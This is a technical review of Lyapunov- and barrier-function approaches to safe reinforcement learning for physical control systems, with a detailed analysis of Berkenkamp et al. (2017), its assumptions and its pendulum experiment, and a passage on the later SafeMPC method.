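# Lyapunov-based safe reinforcement learning for control systems, compared with Berkenkamp et al. (2017)

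## Stability, safe sets and model knowledge

Lyapunov-based safe reinforcement learning is a family of methods that train the controller of a physical system, such as a drone, robot arm or vehicle, by trial and error. They use a mathematical function, called a Lyapunov function, as evidence that the system stays under control. Engineers have used Lyapunov functions to prove stability for more than a century, and reinforcement learning researchers have used them since the early 2000s. *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp et al., 2017) describes an algorithm that learns a controller while guaranteeing, with high probability, that the system never leaves a region from which it can recover. Later methods relax the algorithm's assumptions in different ways, which changes the guarantees they can provide.

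### Learning a controller by trial

The state x of a system is the list of numbers that, together with the action, determines what happens next. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (Kushwaha and Biron, 2026) uses four numbers for a common test problem, a pole hinged on a moving cart: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity. The action u is the horizontal force on the cart. The dynamics f give the next state, x′ = f(x, u), and the policy π is the rule that picks the action, u = π(x). Putting the policy into the dynamics gives the closed loop, x′ = f(x, π(x)). Stability is a property of this loop, so the same machine can be stable under one policy and unstable under another.

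Reinforcement learning searches for a policy that maximises reward, or minimises cost, over time. The algorithm applies actions, records the results, estimates each action's long-run value and shifts the policy towards the actions with better estimates. Its first actions are more or less random. Later it still has to try actions that look worse on the data so far, because only a trial can correct a wrong estimate. Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021) point out in *Safe Learning in Robotics* that such exploratory actions may be unsafe.

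A bad action on a physical machine can break the hardware or injure someone, whereas one in a video game has no effect outside the game. Berkenkamp et al. (2017) give the example of a self-driving car, which would almost certainly crash if it explored at random. Ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms find a good policy only in the long run, and the policies they use while learning have no guarantees.

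### Lyapunov functions

Control theory describes the ability to recover as asymptotic stability. A goal state is stable if, for every distance ε, there is a distance δ such that a system starting within δ of the goal stays within ε of it forever. It is asymptotically stable if nearby trajectories also converge to it. A policy's region of attraction is the set of states from which it brings the system back to the goal. Checking this directly would mean following infinitely many trajectories forever, but a Lyapunov function replaces that task with a test over a single step.

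Put the goal at x = 0. A Lyapunov function v has v(0) = 0 and v(x) > 0 everywhere else, and it satisfies the decrease condition

v(f(x, π(x))) < v(x)

for every x other than 0 in some region. For a number c > 0, the level set of v contains all states with v(x) ≤ c. The textbook theorem on which Berkenkamp and colleagues build concerns continuous dynamics and policies. If the decrease condition holds throughout a level set, every trajectory that starts in the set stays in it and converges to the goal.

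A simple example has one state variable, the closed loop x′ = 0.8x, and v(x) = x². One step gives v(x′) = 0.64x², which is below x² unless x is already 0. The test covers only one step, but the next state lies in the same level set, so the test applies there too, and at every later state. After k steps v has shrunk to 0.64ᵏ times its starting value. A system that starts at x = 1 is at about 0.107 after ten steps, with v near 0.0115.

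The argument also works for nonlinear systems, which usually have no fixed shrinking factor. Within a bounded level set v(x) ≤ c, the one-step drop in v is continuous and positive on the band of states where v is at least some small a > 0, so it has a smallest value m > 0 there. A trajectory therefore takes at most about (c − a)/m steps before v falls below a. Since a can be arbitrarily small, v goes to zero and the state goes to the goal.

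The size of the region of attraction matters when a motor's force is limited, because the policy may then stabilize the system only near the goal. Without control, the system x′ = 1.2x + u moves 20% further from the goal at every step. The policy u = −0.4x turns it into the stable loop x′ = 0.8x. If the motor can deliver only forces between −0.4 and 0.4, the policy saturates beyond |x| = 1. From x = 1.5 the next state is 1.4, so v still decreases. From x = 2 the system stays at 2, and from x = 2.5 it moves to 2.6 and keeps moving away from the goal. The level set x² ≤ c is therefore a region of attraction exactly when c < 4.

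The theorem doesn't provide a method for finding v. *Safe Control with Learned Certificates* (Dawson, Gao and Fan, 2022) explains that a quadratic function always works for a stable linear loop and that standard software can compute it. For a mechanical system, the energy is a natural candidate. Berkenkamp and colleagues use the value function, which is the total future cost under the policy. This total falls with each step if the cost is positive everywhere except at the goal and future costs are not discounted.

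### Barrier functions

Some tasks need no convergence. A drone that must keep out of a building has no particular place to return to. For such tasks the certificate is a barrier function h, with h(x) ≥ 0 on the safe set and h(x) < 0 outside it. In discrete time h is a control barrier function if at every safe state some admissible action achieves

h(f(x, u)) ≥ (1 − γ)h(x), with 0 < γ ≤ 1,

which is the form in *Safe Polytope-in-Polytope Motion Planning and Control with Control Barrier Functions* (2026). If the policy picks such an action at every step, then after k steps h is at least (1 − γ)ᵏ times its starting value, and so never negative. The function h may fall, but in one step it can lose at most a fraction γ of what remains. A small γ slows the approach to the boundary.

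In continuous time, the condition instead limits how fast h can fall, requiring dh/dt ≥ −α(h(x)), where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. On the boundary, where h = 0, h cannot fall further. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019) use this sign convention in *Control Barrier Functions*. Dawson and colleagues, and Kushwaha and Biron, reverse it, making h ≤ 0 the safe side.

In the one-dimensional example, a policy can keep the system safe without making it converge. The policy u = −0.2x gives x′ = x, so the state never changes. With h(x) = 1 − x², the barrier condition holds at every safe state, and the system stays safe forever without getting any closer to the goal. Ames and colleagues take their terms for this difference from computer science, where safety means that bad things never happen and liveness means that good things eventually happen.

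A Lyapunov function can also prove safety if one of its level sets fits inside the safe set. Ames and colleagues consider this test too strict, because the system can never leave any smaller level set it enters. For example, a move from x = 0.5 to x = 0.9 breaks the decrease condition for v = x². The barrier condition permits the same move if γ is at least about 0.75, since h is still 0.19 afterwards.

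A controller cannot always keep a system inside a set that looks safe. With forces between −0.4 and 0.4, for example, the set |x| ≤ 3 contains the state 2.5, from which every admissible action leads outwards. A set is control-invariant if, from every state in it, some admissible action keeps the system inside. The largest such set here is |x| ≤ 2. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen et al., 2026) describes constructing control-invariant sets as perhaps the most fundamental challenge in the field. It is hardest when the actuators have limits, as all real actuators do. A safety filter corrects a proposed action as little as possible, usually by solving a small quadratic program, but it requires such a set to have been found first.

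### Three strengths of guarantee

The word "safe" covers promises of very different strength. Brunke and colleagues distinguish hard, probabilistic and soft constraints, and their soft class includes methods that only penalize violations or limit their expected total. Leaving mere penalties aside, the promises are these:

| Guarantee | Condition | What it still permits |
|---|---|---|
| For every trajectory | The state is safe at every step, from every start in the safe set | No violation, as long as the assumptions hold |
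| With probability at least 1 − δ | The probability that the state is safe at all steps is at least 1 − δ | A violation with probability up to δ |
| On expected cost | The expected total of a cost on unsafe behaviour is at most a budget d | Violations in any single run, if the average stays within budget |

In the 2017 method, δ bounds the probability that the statistical model's error bars miss the true dynamics somewhere. The theorem guarantees that no trajectory starting in the certified region leaves it, but only if the error bars are right. δ is therefore not a crash rate per run, and restarting the machine does not change whether the error bars are right. A per-step safety probability, by contrast, compounds over time. A system that is safe with probability 0.999 at each step, independently of the other steps, gets through 1,000 steps without a violation only about 37% of the time.

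A bound on expected cost does not limit the cost of any single run. If each unsafe step has a cost of 1, a policy with one unsafe step in every run has an expected cost of 1, and so does a policy that is perfect in 99 runs out of 100 and unsafe for 100 steps in the other. This may be acceptable for wear or energy use, but hardly for collisions. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore pairs cost budgets with constrained Markov decision processes, which maximize reward under a limit on expected cost, and limits that must hold in every state with barrier functions. Lyapunov functions can also be used with cost budgets, as bounds on future cost.

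### Safety during learning and after it

Deployment-time safety concerns the final policy, while learning-time safety covers every policy that runs on the machine during training, including exploratory actions. The survey *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) sorts methods by this distinction. Methods for safety after convergence use soft penalties to guide training and may pass through unsafe policies. Methods for safety during training must keep every intermediate policy within the constraints, and they tend to be more conservative because they can explore less of the state space.

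A hard safety guarantee at every state during training also requires some knowledge of the dynamics, according to *State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (2023). In the one-dimensional example, a force of −0.4 at x = 1.9 brings the system back, while a force of +0.4 sends it to 2.68, where it cannot recover. A learner that does not know which way the motor pushes therefore cannot find out safely.

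The method of Berkenkamp et al. (2017) starts with a policy that already stabilizes a small region. It also assumes a known Lipschitz constant, an upper bound on how fast the dynamics can change from one state to another, so a measurement at one state limits what can happen nearby. Learning in a simulator avoids the risk of physical harm during training, but whether the policy is safe on the real machine still depends on how closely the simulator matches it.

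### How much the designer knows about the system

Methods differ most in the knowledge of the dynamics that they require, and four cases cover nearly all of them.

With complete model knowledge, the designer has the system's exact equations, including every mass, length and friction coefficient. The decrease condition then involves only known functions, so a mathematician or a program can try to prove or disprove it.

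More often the designer has a nominal model with bounded or learned error. Berkenkamp et al. and Brunke et al. both write the true dynamics as a known part plus an unknown part. A bound on the unknown part may come from engineering judgement or from data, for instance through a Gaussian process, a statistical model that returns a prediction and an uncertainty at every point. The certificate must then hold for all dynamics within the bound, which reduces the margin somewhat.

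Without that margin, the guarantee weakens by a computable amount. Suppose the barrier condition holds for the model, the model's next state is off by at most ε, and h has Lipschitz constant L. Then h can be up to Lε lower than predicted after each step, and the system stays in the larger set h(x) ≥ −Lε/γ. *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees* (2025) contains a bound of this form for models that work on a compressed version of the state. With L = 2, ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.1, h can fall to −0.2. A smaller γ is more cautious, but it lets h fall further below zero.

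A designer who has only a simulator can compute the next state from any state and action, and can reset or crash the simulated system as often as needed, but has no formula for the dynamics. The designer can test any chosen state, but needs further assumptions, such as a Lipschitz constant, to cover all of them.

Methods with the least model knowledge have only sampled transitions, which record a state, an action and the next state for places the system has visited. Kushwaha and Biron note that the discrete-time Lyapunov and barrier conditions suit such data because they can be checked directly on each record, without derivatives. They also find that the field has moved decisively from model-based to model-free methods since 2017. However, each record can only establish whether the condition holds at one state, not at the states between records.

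### What each kind of evidence can establish

A proof covers infinitely many states and all future time, but it applies to a machine only to the extent that its assumptions hold for that machine. Some of these assumptions, such as the calibration of a statistical model, are hard to confirm on the machine.

An automated check either proves the condition for one specific certificate, policy and model over a whole region or fails to, and some verifiers return a counterexample when it fails. One approach tests a grid of states and requires a large enough margin at each that, given the Lipschitz constant, the condition also holds between grid points. With 100 grid points per axis, that means 10,000 points for a pendulum with two state variables and 100 million for the cart and pole with four. Exact solvers avoid the grid, but Dawson and colleagues report that the computation they need typically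 grows exponentially with the size of the neural network. One method in their 2022 survey had handled networks of only 16 neurons.

A sample test evaluates the condition at finitely many states. Dawson and colleagues stress that a perfect score on the training samples is only statistical evidence that a certificate is valid. If 10,000 new random states all pass, we can be 95% confident that violations occupy less than about 0.03% of the region under the sampling distribution, but the system's trajectories may still pass through that part.

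Simulation tests the whole control loop over many runs and allows fair performance comparisons. It can refute a safety claim by producing a failure, but it establishes good behaviour only for the runs tried and the simulator's physics, which may omit state measurement errors, delays and unmodelled forces.

A robot trial includes all of these, but only for a handful of situations. Singletary and colleagues tested a barrier-function filter on a modified F-16 in fourteen scenarios over five flights. The filter kept the aircraft within every limit, even in tests where the human pilot deliberately tried to exceed them. Even if the scenarios had been independent random draws from the conditions of interest, which they were not, that record would be compatible with a failure rate as high as 19% at 95% confidence. Confidence in such a filter at untried speeds and altitudes therefore has to come mostly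 from the mathematics and the aircraft model.

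## The 2017 method and its evidence

Berkenkamp et al. (2017) combine two older ideas. The first is to restrict a learner to actions that lower a Lyapunov function. The second is to use measurements from a system with partly unknown dynamics to determine where a policy lowers that function.

### Two predecessors

Perkins and Barto (2002), in *Lyapunov Design for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, had the learner switch between a few ready-made controllers instead of choosing raw motor commands. Each controller lowers a Lyapunov function L by at least a fixed amount Δ every time the learner selects it, until the system reaches the goal region. The system therefore reaches the goal region from a state s within L(s)/Δ steps, rounded up, regardless of the order in which the learner picks the controllers. This bound holds for any learner, including one that is exploring, choosing at random or badly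 trained.

Their first test was a simulated pendulum with a motor too weak to lift it straight up, so the learner had to swing it back and forth to build up energy. L was the energy the pendulum still needed to balance upright. The constrained learner could choose only between two controllers that always add energy. The unconstrained learner could choose between full torque in either direction and a balancing controller, with no guarantee of ever reaching the top. In the first ten test trials, the constrained learner always succeeded, in 25 seconds on average, while the unconstrained one succeeded in about half of its trials and averaged 584 seconds. After 20,000 trials the unconstrained learner was faster, at 18.7 seconds against 21.0, partly because a fast swing-up involves briefly pushing against the motion to turn the pendulum around sooner. This momentarily reduces the pendulum's energy,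 which the constraint did not allow.

A simulated three-joint arm showed the same trade-off. The final average cost was 320 with the constraint and 284 without it, but the worst test trial cost 2,412 with it and 244,510 without. In the pendulum tests, a learner for which the energy-adding controllers were optional still ran out of time in some trials. The better worst-case results therefore came from the constraint, not from the quality of the controllers.

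All of this requires known dynamics. Perkins and Barto acknowledge that a learner with known dynamics could train in simulation, where safety during learning is not an issue.

*Safe Learning of Regions of Attraction for Uncertain, Nonlinear Systems* (Berkenkamp, Moriconi and colleagues, 2016) dropped this requirement but kept the policy fixed. The dynamics consist of a known model and an unknown error, and the task is to find the size of the policy's region of attraction without ever leaving it. The paper works in continuous time, where the Lyapunov function's rate of change depends linearly on the unknown error. A Gaussian process for the error therefore gives a Gaussian process for the rate of change, with error bars. The algorithm looks for the largest level set in which the upper error bar on this rate is below a small negative margin at every grid point. It then measures the most uncertain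 state in that set and repeats the search.

Berkenkamp et al. (2017) tested their method on a simulated pendulum that cannot recover once it leans more than 30 degrees. The initial model left out friction and assumed a mass of 0.10 kg instead of the true 0.15 kg. Used alone, it wrongly classed some states from which the pendulum falls as safe. After 100 measurements, the learned safe region lay inside the true one and was somewhat smaller.

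A discrete-time version would need measurements only of the state, not of its rate of change. But Berkenkamp and colleagues point out that there is no exact formula for a Gaussian process's error bars after it passes through a nonlinear Lyapunov function. The 2017 method uses a Lipschitz bound instead, and it also changes the policy while it learns.

### What the 2017 method assumes

The next state is f(x, u) = f₀(x, u) + g(x, u), where f₀ is a known prior model and g is its unknown error. The learner can apply an action and record a noisy measurement of the next state. Berkenkamp and colleagues need the following assumptions for their safety proof.

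| Assumption | Its role |
|---|---|
| A known prior model f₀, possibly quite wrong | Gives the statistical model a starting point and helps an engineer design the first policy |
| Deterministic dynamics | Makes a test over one step valid for every later step |
| Full observation of the state | Lets the policy act on x and the model learn from x |
| Dynamics and policy with known Lipschitz constants | Carries the test from grid points to the states between them |
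| Calibrated confidence bounds | Turn the model's error bars into a limit on the true dynamics |
| A given Lyapunov function v | Supplies the level sets that the algorithm tries to certify |
| An initial policy that stabilizes a small region | Provides the first safe data and covers the states nearest the goal |

After n measurements, the model predicts a next state μₙ(x, u) with uncertainty σₙ(x, u). The model is calibrated if there is a number βₙ for each n such that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true next state lies within βₙσₙ(x, u) of the prediction for all states, actions and n simultaneously. Error bars that are right at only 95% of states don't satisfy this, since the remaining 5% could include the states where the system escapes.

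The safety proof works for any statistical model with this property. To prove that exploration works, Berkenkamp et al. use a Gaussian process and assume that g has a bounded norm in the function space of the process's kernel. The kernel k(x, x′) specifies how strongly the model's errors at two states are correlated, and the norm measures how rough a function is relative to the kernel. The bound on the norm also yields a value for βₙ, but a finite set of measurements cannot determine this bound, so someone must supply it. Later work examines such bounds more closely.

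The method allows noisy measurements but assumes that the motion itself is deterministic, so a gust of wind that pushes a drone off course violates the assumption. Perkins and Barto's second theorem covers random dynamics. It guarantees that the system eventually reaches the goal region, but sets no absolute limit on how long this takes.

### From error bars to a certified region

A Gaussian process predicts the error g at a new state from the errors measured at similar states, weighted by the kernel. The prediction's uncertainty is small near the data and returns to its prior value far from them. With prior variance 1 and noise variance 0.01, one measurement at a state reduces the variance there to 1 − 1/1.01, or about 0.01. At a state where the error has a prior correlation of 0.5 with the error at the measured state, the variance falls to 1 − 0.25/1.01, or about 0.75.

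The decrease condition concerns v at the next state, not the next state itself. If Lᵥ is a Lipschitz constant of v, an error of βσ in the next state can change v by at most Lᵥβσ. This gives an upper bound on the next Lyapunov value:

uₙ(x, u) = v(μₙ₋₁(x, u)) + Lᵥβₙσₙ₋₁(x, u).

The subscript distinguishes the bound uₙ from the action u. The lower bound lₙ has a minus sign in place of the plus. The algorithm keeps the tightest bounds from any round, so a later measurement never loosens them.

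If uₙ(x, π(x)) < v(x) at every state in a level set, the level set is a region of attraction. The algorithm checks this condition on a grid in which every state is within τ of some grid point, measured by the sum of the absolute differences along the axes.

To find the margin that covers the states between grid points, compare a state x with its grid point z. The policy's actions at the two differ by at most Lπ‖x − z‖, so the inputs to the dynamics differ by at most (Lπ + 1)‖x − z‖. The next states therefore differ by at most L_f(Lπ + 1)‖x − z‖, and the values of v there by at most Lᵥ times as much. The starting values v(x) and v(z) differ by at most Lᵥ‖x − z‖. Adding the two, the one-step change in v varies by at most L_Δv‖x − z‖, where

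L_Δv = LᵥL_f(Lπ + 1) + Lᵥ.

The test at each grid point is therefore

uₙ(x, π(x)) < v(x) − L_Δv·τ.

If it holds at a grid point, v falls at every state within τ of that point, provided that the error bars are right.

The algorithm repeats five steps:

1. It adjusts the policy to lower the predicted long-run cost, with a penalty on states where the upper bound uₙ is high compared with v.
2. It applies the test to the new policy and looks for the largest level set in which every grid point passes. This level set, v(x) ≤ cₙ, is the certified region.
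3. It lists the safe experiments, which are the pairs of a state in the region and an action with uₙ(x, u) ≤ cₙ.
4. It picks the safe pair with the widest gap between upper and lower bound, drives the system to that state and applies the action.
5. It adds the measurement to the Gaussian process.

The guarantee comes from the test in step 2, not the penalty in step 1. The test applies to whatever policy the optimizer has produced. If the certified region shrinks, the algorithm can go back to the previous policy.

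Step 3 is less strict than the decrease condition. An experimental action may raise v as long as the next state stays inside the certified region, because the policy can bring the system back from anywhere in that region. This lets the method try actions that its current policy would never take. For example, if the certified region is v ≤ 0.5 and the system is at a state with v = 0.2, an action is safe if the upper bound on v at the next state is 0.4, even though v may double.

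Step 4 always chooses experiments for the information they provide. Berkenkamp et al. (2017) was published at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, and one of its three anonymous reviewers asked how the algorithm balanced exploration and exploitation, since it seemed only to explore. The policy does improve from round to round, but step 4 does not account for the control cost incurred during the experiments.

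### What the theorems promise

Theorem 1 is the textbook result on level sets. By Theorem 2, if every grid point in a level set passes the grid test for a given policy, then with probability at least 1 − δ the decrease condition holds throughout the level set, which is then a region of attraction under that policy.

Theorem 3 extends this to a policy that keeps changing. With probability at least 1 − δ, the certified region in every round lies inside the true region of attraction of that round's policy. This probability does not fall as the number of rounds grows, because calibration covers all states, actions and rounds together. If it covered only one policy or one round, each update would add another chance of error.

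Theorem 4 gives three guarantees for exploration, which hold together with probability at least 1 − δ under the additional assumptions on g and the noise. First, the certified region lies inside the true region of attraction. Second, the experiments do not take the system out of the true region. Third, after a finite number n* of measurements, the algorithm has found at least as many safe state-action pairs as an idealized algorithm that starts from the same initial set and has the next Lyapunov value to within ε. It also never certifies more than an idealized algorithm with perfect information could.

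A finite n* may still be very large. For a fixed policy, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2016) give a condition of the form n*/(βγ) ≥ C·(N + 1)/ε², where γ measures how much n measurements can reveal about the unknown function, C collects constants, and N is the number of grid states that the ideal competitor can certify. The 2017 bound has a similar form but counts state-action pairs instead of states. Other things equal, a grid with ten times as many points raises the required ratio about tenfold, and halving ε raises it fourfold. The result shows that safe exploration doesn't stop short of what the competitor could reach, but it is not a practical estimate of how long learning takes.

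The rule in step 4 also assumes that the system can reach the chosen state. A reviewer of Berkenkamp et al. (2017) objected that reinforcement learning cannot just sample state-action pairs and may need to plan several steps ahead. For instance, a pendulum with a weak motor can't hold still at every angle. To test it at a certain angle and speed, the controller has to find a trajectory that reaches both at the same time.

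Berkenkamp and colleagues concede that the rule implicitly assumes reachability, and say that unreachable parts of the state space limit any safe exploration scheme. In practice, they propose using an exploration strategy that steers towards uncertain states, and switching to the certified policy whenever the next step might leave the region. This keeps the system safely inside the region, but if it never reaches the selected pairs, Theorem 4 no longer guarantees that the region will grow.

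### A worked example

A one-dimensional system illustrates the method, with f(x, u) = x + 0.4u on the interval from −1 to 1, the policy π(x) = −0.5x and v(x) = x². The closed loop is again x′ = 0.8x, so v decreases everywhere except at the goal. The algorithm is not given this fact and has to establish it from error bars.

On this interval Lᵥ = 2, L_f = 1 and Lπ = 0.5, which makes L_Δv = 2 × 1 × 1.5 + 2 = 5. With τ = 0.002 the margin is 0.01. Suppose that the model's prediction happens to be exactly right, that β = 2 and that the uncertainty σ is the same at every state. The upper bound is 0.64x² + 4σ, and the test becomes

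0.64x² + 4σ < x² − 0.01, or 0.36x² > 4σ + 0.01.

The test passes only for |x| above 0.5 with σ = 0.02, above about 0.29 with σ = 0.005, and above about 0.17 even with a perfect model (σ = 0). Closer to the goal, v is so small that its decrease is less than the fixed margin. A finer grid shrinks the region where the test fails but never eliminates it. With a grid ten times finer and σ = 0, the test still fails for |x| below about 0.05.

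The condition "every grid point in the level set passes" therefore cannot be met literally near the goal, so the initial policy has to cover these states. In their appendix, Berkenkamp and colleagues accept the initial safe set directly, even where the strict test fails. From further out, the system descends into the initial set, and the initial policy then brings it to the goal. The exemption applies only to the initial policy's actions, so a new policy that acts differently near the goal is not automatically exempt.

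The initial set also determines whether learning can start. Suppose the initial policy covers |x| ≤ 0.3 and σ is 0.02. Every grid point beyond 0.5 passes, but the states between 0.3 and 0.5 fail, and a level set can't have a hole in it, so the certified region stays at |x| ≤ 0.3. The region starts to grow only after measurements inside it reduce σ just outside it to about 0.0056. The requirement is looser further out, where v falls by more per step. At |x| = 1, the test passes with σ up to about 0.087.

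Some of the test's strictness comes from loose bounds rather than uncertainty about the dynamics. At x = 0.3 with σ = 0.02, the true next state lies between 0.20 and 0.28, so v certainly falls. The state still fails the test, because the test uses the slope of v at the edge of the interval, where v is steepest. Over the states relevant to x = 0.3, the slope is at most about 0.60. With this local value, the upper bound is about 0.082 and the limit about 0.087, so the state passes.

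Below |x| = 0.2, no choice of constants helps, because the error bars of ±0.04 are wider than the true step of 0.2|x| towards the goal. The model's predictions therefore include the possibility that the system is moving away. The uncertainty has to shrink towards zero as the system approaches the goal. The 2016 pendulum experiment achieves this with the product of a linear kernel and a standard smooth kernel, which keeps the model error below a multiple of the distance from the goal with high probability.

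### The cost of the grid

In Theorem 2, τ limits the sum of the distances along all axes between a state and its nearest grid point. In d dimensions, this allows τ/d along each axis, so neighbouring points can be at most 2τ/d apart. A region with sides of length 2 then needs d/τ points per axis and (d/τ)ᵈ in total. The table shows the total for τ = 0.01.

| State variables | Points per axis | Grid points |
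|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 200 | 40,000 |
| 3 | 300 | 27 million |
| 4 | 400 | about 2.6 × 10¹⁰ |

At a million points per second, checking a pendulum with two state variables takes 0.04 seconds, and checking a cart and pole with four takes about seven hours. A drone with twelve state variables would require checking about 9 × 10³⁶ points. The algorithm must repeat the check for every new policy.

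Each check also requires a prediction from the Gaussian process. *inverted pendulum*, a notebook with code for the 2016 method, warns that the code runs very slowly and that these repeated predictions are the main bottleneck. According to the notebook, a less conservative Lipschitz constant would help because it permits a coarser grid.

The policy also affects how many grid points are needed. If the policy in the worked example had a Lipschitz constant of 10 instead of 0.5, L_Δv would rise from 5 to 24. The grid would have to be 4.8 times finer to keep the same margin, which in four dimensions means about 530 times as many points. Neural network policies may need a much finer grid than their true Lipschitz constant would require, because a safe estimate of that constant may be far too high.

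A reviewer of Berkenkamp and colleagues suspected that the method would scale poorly, noting that its runtime could be exponential in the dimension. The reviewer also complained that they had dismissed the curse of dimensionality by saying that the policy can always be computed offline. Offline computation avoids delays while the system is operating, but it doesn't reduce the number of grid points. The defence in the 2016 paper was that the method assumes very little about the unknown part of the dynamics, although the discretization may be conservative and the computation heavy. That seems fair for two state variables, but for twelve, generality doesn't help if the test is too computationally demanding to run.

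### The value function as a Lyapunov function

The theorems assume that v is given. In their experiment, Berkenkamp and colleagues use the value function as v, since a reinforcement learning algorithm computes it anyway. They start from v(x) = r(x, π(x)) + v(f(x, π(x))), where r is the cost of one step, and then write v(x) ≤ v(f(x, π(x))). This inequality is backwards, because the cost is positive away from the goal and v(x) must therefore be larger than the value at the next state. It is evidently a misprint, as the corrected inequality is the decrease condition that the argument needs.

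Discounting is a less trivial matter. The equation above adds up future costs at full weight, whereas the paper's learning problem gives a cost k steps ahead the weight γᵏ, with γ below 1. Write J for this discounted value and x′ for the next state. Then

J(x) = r(x) + γJ(x′), so J(x′) = (J(x) − r(x))/γ.

The next value is lower than the present one exactly when J(x) − r(x) < γJ(x), that is, when

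r(x) > (1 − γ)J(x).

The right-hand side is a weighted average of the present cost and all future costs, with weights (1 − γ)γᵏ that add up to 1. The discounted value therefore falls only where the present cost is above this average. At γ = 1, the right-hand side is zero if the total cost is finite, so the value falls wherever the present cost is positive.

For the stable loop x′ = 0.8x with r = x², the condition holds for every γ between 0 and 1, because the costs only get smaller. For the unstable loop x′ = 1.2x with γ = 0.5, heavy discounting keeps the value function finite even though the state diverges. The value function is J(x) = x²/(1 − 0.72), or about 3.57x². It is zero at the goal and positive elsewhere, as a Lyapunov function must be, but it grows by 44% at every step. The condition fails because the present cost, x², is less than the discounted average cost, about 1.79x².

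Stable systems can also violate the condition. For example, a pendulum that must first swing away from the goal to gain momentum may pass through a low-cost state before a high-cost one, and J rises between the two.

None of this invalidates the certificate, because the algorithm tests whether v decreases at every grid point, taking the error bars into account. In the unstable example, the test would fail everywhere and the algorithm would certify nothing. A poor candidate makes the certified region too small or empty, which reduces performance but not safety. The algorithm would need this test even without discounting, because the value function is calculated approximately from the model's mean prediction and might not decrease on the true system.

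One reviewer of Berkenkamp et al. (2017) raised a different concern about this choice. If the same function represents both cost and risk, it is hard to describe tasks in which the most rewarding states are right next to the most dangerous ones, such as car racing, where the car is fastest close to the edge of the track. The theory allows a v unrelated to the cost, so only the experiment has this restriction. But someone has to find such a v, and the level sets of a function that decreases towards one goal state still fit a racing line badly. The reviewer added that many real systems have safety rules like "everything is fine as long as you don't push this button", which a smooth function of the state doesn't capture well either.

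### The pendulum experiment

Berkenkamp et al. (2017) test their method on only one system, a simulated inverted pendulum with two state variables. They limit the motor's torque so that the pendulum falls once it leans beyond a certain angle. Their prior model is linear, assumes too low a mass and neglects friction. The initial policy is optimal for this model, so it applies too little torque and stabilizes the simulated pendulum only in a small region around the upright position.

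The learned policy is a neural network with two hidden layers of 32 neurons each. A piecewise linear function approximates the value function. The algorithm starts in the small initial region and collects 50 data points by the steps above.

The certified region grew considerably but stayed inside the true region of attraction of the learned policy. Berkenkamp et al. could check this only in a simulator, where they could compute the true region from the exact equations. The learned policy also controlled the pendulum much better than the initial one. They took all 50 measurements "without the pendulum ever falling down", in the words of the abstract.

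The comparison with the true region is the most informative of these results, because it found no unsafe state in the certified region, which includes states that the pendulum never visited. The absence of falls at 50 points is weak evidence by itself. If the points had been independent trials, that result would still be compatible with a failure rate of nearly 6% at 95% confidence. The comparison covers only one pendulum, one prior model and one kernel that suits the model's errors.

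The authors acknowledge that the experiment also departs from the theory in three ways. Most importantly, they fix β at 2. The theoretical values are very conservative. With the 2016 paper's formula, for example, the error bars would have to be more than 360 standard deviations wide after 100 measurements, with δ = 0.05 and the information term set to just 1. The 2017 formula gives much narrower bounds, but the authors still found them too conservative for efficient learning.

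With β = 2, the error bars hold with high probability at each state separately (about 95% for a single Gaussian prediction), but no longer at all states jointly. If the errors at 20 distant states were independent, all 20 predictions would lie within their bars about 39% of the time. Real errors are correlated, so this figure is only illustrative. But Theorems 2 to 4 assume joint coverage, and without it they give no probability that the certified region is safe. Berkenkamp and colleagues say their practical algorithm keeps the safety guarantees. That is true with a valid β, but doubtful for the version that ran on the pendulum.

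Berkenkamp et al. (2017) also use local Lipschitz constants of v instead of one constant for the whole state space. This speeds up exploration a great deal, and it doesn't weaken the proof as long as each local constant covers every state that the error bars and the grid cell allow, as it does at x = 0.3 in the worked example.

The last difference between the practical algorithm and the theory is in the policy update. The theory requires the policy with the largest certifiable region, which nobody knows how to compute in general. The practical algorithm instead uses gradient descent on cost and penalty, which may settle on a worse policy. Berkenkamp et al. therefore give up the exploration guarantee of Theorem 4, so the region is not guaranteed to grow to the size the theory describes. It did grow in the pendulum experiment, with only 50 measurements.

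The reviewers disagreed about how significant the work was. One, who did not recommend acceptance, found the theorems hard to relate to practice and the pendulum too simple a domain. Another recommended acceptance but wanted a harder test. The reviewer who had asked about exploration also wanted an example of a real system where the method would be useful, and doubted that it would be "all that useful in application exactly as it is presented". Berkenkamp and colleagues give no such example and call their results a first step towards algorithms for real-world problems.

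## Later proofs from learned statistical models

The 2017 method certifies a whole region in advance by checking every point of a grid. Several later methods drop the grid but still learn a model with error bars and act only where the error bars rule out an unsafe outcome. SafeMPC checks a short plan from the current state, while ActSafe compares whole policies by their worst plausible cost. Both lose their guarantee if the error bars are too narrow, and their width depends on a number that can't be determined from measurements.

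### Planning a way back

*Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration* (Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues, 2018) presents SafeMPC, a method that builds on model predictive control. At every step, the controller plans a short sequence of actions, applies only the first, observes the new state and plans again. The true dynamics are again a known prior model f₀ plus an unknown error g, which a Gaussian process learns.

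A plan of several steps raises a difficulty that the one-step test of 2017 did not have. After the first planned step, the controller has a set of possible states instead of a single one, and the next prediction must start from the whole set. SafeMPC encloses each set in an ellipsoid and computes the next ellipsoid as follows:

1. It linearizes the prior model at the centre of the ellipsoid. A linear map turns an ellipsoid into another ellipsoid.
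2. It shifts the result by the Gaussian process's prediction of g at the centre.
3. It adds a margin of βσ + ½L₂l² + L_g·l in each coordinate, where l is the largest distance from the centre to the edge. The first term is the error bar at the centre. The second covers the curvature of the prior model, with L₂ as the Lipschitz constant of its gradient. The third covers the change in g between centre and edge.
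4. It encloses the sum in a new ellipsoid, from which the next step starts.

If the error bars are right, every ellipsoid contains the true state, so the bound holds at all steps simultaneously with probability at least 1 − δ.

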